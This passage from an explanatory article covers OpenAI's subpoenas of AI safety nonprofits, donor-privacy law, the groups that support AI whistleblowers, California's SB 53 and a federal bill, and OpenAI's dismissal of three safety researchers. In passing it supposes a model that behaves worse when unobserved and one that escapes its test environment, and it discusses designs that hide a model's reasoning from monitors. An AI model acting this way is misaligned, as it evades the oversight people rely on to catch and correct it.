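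Calvin cited this as a judge chastising OpenAI for its conduct. It does suggest that the court thought OpenAI was asking for too much, and it would have made the request about bids hard to enforce. But it did not settle whether OpenAI could see the groups' donor lists or their messages about SB 53.

### The right to keep supporters private

The nonprofits could also have relied on the First Amendment. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to reveal its members' names. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, and the Court decided that disclosure would deter people from joining. The same principle can protect donors. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down California's requirement that charities report their largest donors to the attorney general.

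This protection also applies to private lawsuits, because a court would have to enforce the demand. The main Ninth Circuit decision is *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), which came from the fight over California's ban on same-sex marriage. Opponents of the ban wanted its supporters' internal campaign messages. The court set out two steps:

1. The group has to show that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining, supporting or working with it.
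2. The other side then has to show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that its request is carefully tailored.

The campaigners did not have to hand over their internal messages. The judges accepted fairly general evidence of harm, since people obviously discuss strategy less freely if their opponents may read what they say.

OpenAI's request about gifts from Musk would probably have passed this test because it was narrow and closely related to the counterclaims, although Musk could have answered it too. The groups were willing to answer it anyway.

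OpenAI's demand for the names of all Encode's donors would have been much harder to defend, because a gift from someone with no connection to Musk was irrelevant to whether he had harassed OpenAI. Encode would still have needed evidence that disclosure would deter donors, and it couldn't have claimed secrecy for grants that were already public. OpenAI could have offered to let only its lawyers see the names, which under *Perry* can reduce the harm from disclosure but doesn't automatically defeat the objection.

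*Perry* protects private discussions within a campaign's core group, and Encode's internal plans for SB 53 were very close to that. Its messages to legislators and reporters were less clearly protected. Encode's better argument about those messages was that most had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

### What the subpoenas cost

Exercising a legal right to refuse a subpoena can take money and staff time. Encode found lawyers who worked without charge, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston also had to find a lawyer and, as Midas's only employee, had nobody to take over his other work while he dealt with the subpoenas. Neither group has published the hours it spent. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that full compliance would have required extensive searches and large legal fees. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith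 by offering to pay those fees.

After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance for Midas, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Without insurance, a watchdog that accuses rich companies of wrongdoing could use up its money defending even a weak lawsuit.

Johnston said the subpoena "kind of made us uninsurable". One insurer gave the dispute as its reason for refusing, so his claim is credible in that case. The others might have refused a tiny group with powerful opponents anyway, and he hadn't tried to buy this cover before, so there is no earlier offer to compare with their refusals. Midas doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it has since found insurance.

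There are also no published figures on whether the publicity brought in donations. Midas was still hiring that autumn and LASST's grants grew in 2026, but no evidence links either to the subpoenas.

There is no public evidence that Musk funded the nonprofits. OpenAI still accuses him of running a smear campaign through intermediaries and coordinating with Zuckerberg against the company, but even if that is true, it doesn't show that he funded them.

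## Legal, financial and technical help for whistleblowers

OpenAI subpoenaed organisations that had chosen to campaign against it. An employee who worries about a model usually has more to lose, including a salary, shares and a career in a small industry. AIWI, Psst.org, LASST and The Signals Network each help such employees at a different stage, and the four organisations refer people to one another.

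### Why a warning may have no legal protection

US law often protects people who report crimes better than people who report dangers. There is no single federal whistleblower law. One statute covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Laws for private-sector workers mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports of lawbreaking. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee if one had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body.

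In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining about this gap. They said many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees*, OpenAI and Anthropic then dropped such agreements.

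The gap has since narrowed in California. The state's labour code already protected workers who reported a violation of any law to the government or inside the company. SB 53 made it unlawful for a large frontier developer to break its own safety framework, so the code now protects employees who report that too. The act expressly preserves this right for employees outside safety jobs. But an employee who reports a danger the company never promised to deal with may still have no protection.

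Computer-crime statutes and the federal whistleblower programme for securities law, both mentioned in AIWI's *Contact Hub*, may also help. The securities programme might apply if a company hid a major risk from investors. Few engineers could work out whether these laws apply to their case without a lawyer.

### Asking an expert first

AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service for insiders who aren't yet sure that something is wrong. The employee sends a question through a secure form, leaving out anything confidential, and chooses suitable experts together with AIWI. AIWI then passes back the experts' answers through an encrypted tool.

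For example, an engineer might have found that a model behaves worse when it seems to believe nobody is watching. The engineer could ask how large a difference is normal in such tests without naming the model or the company. AIWI hopes an answer will resolve many concerns. If it doesn't, AIWI refers the person to a lawyer or support group, and can later introduce the same experts to them.

The answers can only be as specific as the question, and some concerns, such as one about an unreleased model's design, may be impossible to explain without revealing the secret. The field is also small, so an expert might guess which company the question is about. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, now works at Anthropic and is among the supporters AIWI thanks on its website. An Anthropic employee might therefore want to know whom AIWI plans to ask.

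AIWI also warns that its conversations with people seeking advice on finding help aren't legally privileged. A court could order AIWI to disclose them, and OpenAI's subpoenas show how this could happen. AIWI therefore tells people to save the details for a lawyer, who can consult technical experts under privilege.

AIWI doesn't appear to publish how many questions it has handled. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended AIWI's largest known grant in 2025. AIWI also relies on dozens of outside experts and supporters.

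### Raising the concern inside the company

Most insiders tell their employer before they tell anyone else. AIWI found that in past AI and technology whistleblowing cases, people usually went outside the company only after an internal report had failed. About three-quarters of people who received awards from the US securities regulator had first tried to fix the problem internally. Neither finding shows how often internal reports fail, because a problem that a company fixes rarely becomes a whistleblowing case.

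Employees can sometimes keep their jobs after taking concerns outside the company. Shane Jones, an engineer who still works at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator could produce harmful pictures from harmless requests. AIWI says Microsoft resisted at first, but blocked some prompts and improved its filters after his warnings drew attention from the press, the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission.

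In July 2025, AIWI and a coalition of whistleblower groups, AI organisations and academics began asking AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies and figures on how well the systems worked. OpenAI was the only one of the six targeted companies that had already published its policy, which it did under pressure over its exit agreements. The campaign's success therefore depends on whether the others publish theirs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral were among the companies without a public policy at the time.

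Asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies is a modest request, because these policies contain procedures, not trade secrets, and companies in other industries routinely publish theirs. Insiders told AIWI that they didn't know their company's procedure and felt uncomfortable asking. Asking the personnel department how to blow the whistle may give an employee away, whereas anyone can read a published policy unnoticed. But a good policy doesn't guarantee that managers will follow it.

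SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, but it doesn't require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation. It must also share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Staff who report anonymously may still be identifiable if only a few people knew about the problem.

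### Waiting for a second report

Some employees have only part of the evidence, or don't want to be the first to speak. Psst.org, a nonprofit founded by three people who had supported whistleblowers, offers them a digital safe. The employee deposits a report, which stays sealed until someone else at the same organisation reports a similar problem. Psst loosely modelled the safe on Callisto, a system that matches sexual assault reports about the same alleged perpetrator.

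Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst in 2025 on a more secure version. Nora Trapp, who described the project for the lab, sets out a process with four steps:

1. The employee's own device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst, can read it.
2. The system checks that the person really belongs to the organisation.
3. Software splits the encrypted report into fragments and stores them on servers that different organisations run.
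4. When a second report arrives about the same organisation and subject, the servers send their fragments to Psst, which can then reassemble and decrypt both reports.

If five servers each held a fragment and any three fragments were enough to recover a report, the report would survive the failure of two servers, and two dishonest operators couldn't release it early. Three operators who colluded would get only the encrypted text.

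The second step is difficult because the employer must not find out. In one prototype, the employee sends a random shopping list from a work email account to a personal one. The company's mail server signs the message, which proves that the sender has an account there, and the random list proves that the sender is the person using the safe. Another prototype confirms that LinkedIn has verified the person's work address. A third checks whether the person is on the company's network and disguises the site they are visiting. The email and network checks both involve the employer's systems, which is awkward because Psst tells people not to contact it from a work device or network.

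Much of this is still a prototype. AIWI's *Psst.org* says only Psst's legal team can decrypt a request for help, so for now users have to trust those lawyers. Psst's website has advertised a contract, lasting about three months, for an engineer to oversee the next version of the safe.

Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, 55 of them through a test version of the safe. Co-founder Jennifer Gibson said in GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* that most people wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately, and that the matching system had found at least one match. Psst has therefore mostly been a legal helpline. It helped a Microsoft employee expose the company's AI contracts with oil companies, and found a lawyer for WhatsApp's former security chief, who sued Meta for allegedly ignoring security flaws. Neither case was about the catastrophic risks that concern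 groups such as Encode.

The safe may not work well for those risks. If a dangerous model escaped its test environment, only a handful of people might know, and perhaps only one of them would file a report. Even if two people reported the same problem, they could file it under different headings, which might prevent a match. Someone who thought the danger was immediate would do better to use the safe's option to ask Psst for a lawyer.

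### Paying for lawyers, rent and security

AIWI estimates that legal fees commonly total $20,000 to $200,000 when an employer retaliates. Someone who reports fraud against the government can often find a lawyer who will work for a share of the money recovered. A warning about a lawful but dangerous model recovers no money, so charitable help matters more in such cases.

LASST's AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund covers legal expenses in the United States. Current and former employees, contractors and other insiders can apply without proving financial need. People who support a whistleblower, such as relatives or journalists, can also apply, but LASST considers their financial need. The fund can pay for advice before a disclosure, for a lawsuit over retaliation, for the response to a subpoena or for a technical expert who helps the lawyers. LASST prefers to pay expenses after they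 are incurred but can pay in advance. Its own lawyers also give free, privileged advice.

The fund will pay for legal advice on how to go public, but not for public relations, living costs, security, mental health care or career support. It also won't support anyone who obtained information illegally, so an employee should talk to a lawyer before copying any files. AIWI recommends making the first contact from a new encrypted email account on a personal device and describing the problem only in very general terms.

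The Signals Network, which has supported whistleblowers since 2017, can help with much of what LASST excludes. It handled roughly 40 cases in a recent year, about a third of them in technology.

| | LASST's fund | Psst.org | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | AI safety | Technology and government | Many industries |
| Where | US legal matters | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Free legal advice | Yes | Yes | Often |
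| Fees of outside lawyers | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Living costs during a case | No | Yes | Yes, but not long-term |
| Security and mental health | No | Yes | Yes |
| Media training and career support | No | Yes | Yes |

All three decide case by case, so being eligible doesn't guarantee a grant. AIWI advises people to approach one group first, because each additional conversation lets more people know about the case. The groups can then split the costs. For example, LASST might pay the lawyer while another group helps with rent. Most whistleblower organisations have no AI specialists, so AIWI offers to supply them.

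It is unclear how many large cases the groups could afford. LASST doesn't appear to have published the size of its fund or the number of grants it has made. Its entire 2024 revenue would have paid for fewer than four cases at the top of AIWI's range. The grants it receives have grown since, but they also have to pay for its other work. Psst's largest known grant, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026, would cover only one case at that price.

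### What SB 53 protects

SB 53's special protections apply to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who tests models for dangerous abilities would probably qualify, but an engineer who discovered such an ability while working on a different product might not. The definition doesn't mention contractors.

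The employee may report either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's safety rules. They don't have to be right, as long as they have reasonable cause for their belief. Catastrophic risk has the same high threshold as in the rest of the act, so a warning that a model might seriously injure 20 people wouldn't qualify by itself.

The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside safety researchers aren't on the list, so an employee who goes only to them can't rely on this part of the law.

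If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. They must first show that their report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by the much stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because the company holds most of the records. Under the text the California Legislature passed, a judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would scare other employees out of speaking up.

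An employee who wins can recover legal fees, though perhaps only after years of paying them. SB 53's $1 million penalties don't apply to retaliation, so under the act itself the employee has to bring the case. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on the warnings received from covered employees, which should give the first public indication of how many people use the law.

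### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would apply nationwide and cover many more people. It would protect reports about a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
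| Dangers they may report | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Lawbreaking they may report | Violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law involving AI |
| Security | No separate category | Lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI |
| Who may receive the report | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and internal investigators |
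| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

An employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court and request a jury trial. Employers couldn't use a contract to remove these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

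Sayidali and colleagues argue that the bill's standard isn't unusually broad, because federal law has used it for government employees for decades. They also think it suits AI better than California's threshold for catastrophic risk. They are probably right, since an employee can rarely estimate casualties before an accident. But the bill wouldn't protect disclosures to the press or offer a financial reward.

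Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate sent it to the committee that handles labour law. Encode, Secure AI Project, Psst and The Signals Network all support it. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any one senator can block by objecting. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

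The defence bill may be the last chance to pass the whistleblower protections in this Congress. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that lawmakers still had to negotiate and pass the bill, with little time left. If the protections don't become law before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

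On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dismissals are a useful test of the law, although the two sides disagree about whether the researchers' warnings had anything to do with them.

The researchers had opposed new model designs that would make an AI system's reasoning harder for people to read. Reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to catch a system misbehaving. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak.

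Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI suspected the three of giving confidential model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

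OpenAI said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's full statement, in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described publicly, but OpenAI hasn't said what the breach was. It said Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

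The researchers all deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They also say that OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
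- Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal on model designs with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

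OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its model designs secret, because competitors could copy them and leaked designs could help a hostile government build dangerous systems. Anthropic agreed that autumn to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, but told its own staff not to share model architectures with them. No company could let every employee decide which secrets were safe to share. But OpenAI's interest in secrecy doesn't show that the three shared any secrets.

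SB 53 would probably cover Korbak, since he helped investigate a serious incident. Balesni and Wang also worked on safety, but OpenAI could dispute whether they were responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researchers' internal warnings are the best basis for a claim. Balesni, for example, discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI could reply that asking the industry to avoid a type of design is a policy argument, not a report of a specific danger.

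Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would be much harder to protect, because neither is on SB 53's list. The federal bill would have covered all three whatever their job titles and offered them double back pay, but it wouldn't have protected disclosures to outside researchers either.

If the researchers could show that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to give a court the kind of detail it has withheld from the public. OpenAI would probably win if it proved that they had leaked designs, but probably not if it only referred vaguely to lost trust. LASST's fund could in principle help pay for such a case, and The Signals Network or Psst could help with living costs.

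It isn't clear from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI had tolerated much open criticism, and Korbak had posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what it did. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal. But it is hard to see why OpenAI couldn't have given the researchers themselves a written explanation. In 2024, OpenAI had also fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document.

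The case also creates a problem for the groups that advise insiders. AIWI and Psst recommend contacting them on Signal, and Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, but an employer looking for a leak may see these precautions as evidence of guilt. Employees can reduce this risk by using Signal only to seek help for themselves and keeping work conversations on approved channels, but the two are hard to keep separate when talking to outsiders is part of the job.

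In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers asked the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI says it agrees with their broader recommendations and is bringing in outside assessors. Written rules on which subjects and channels are off limits would protect both the company's secrets and its staff. Without them, Korbak says, his former colleagues are afraid to talk to outsiders at all.
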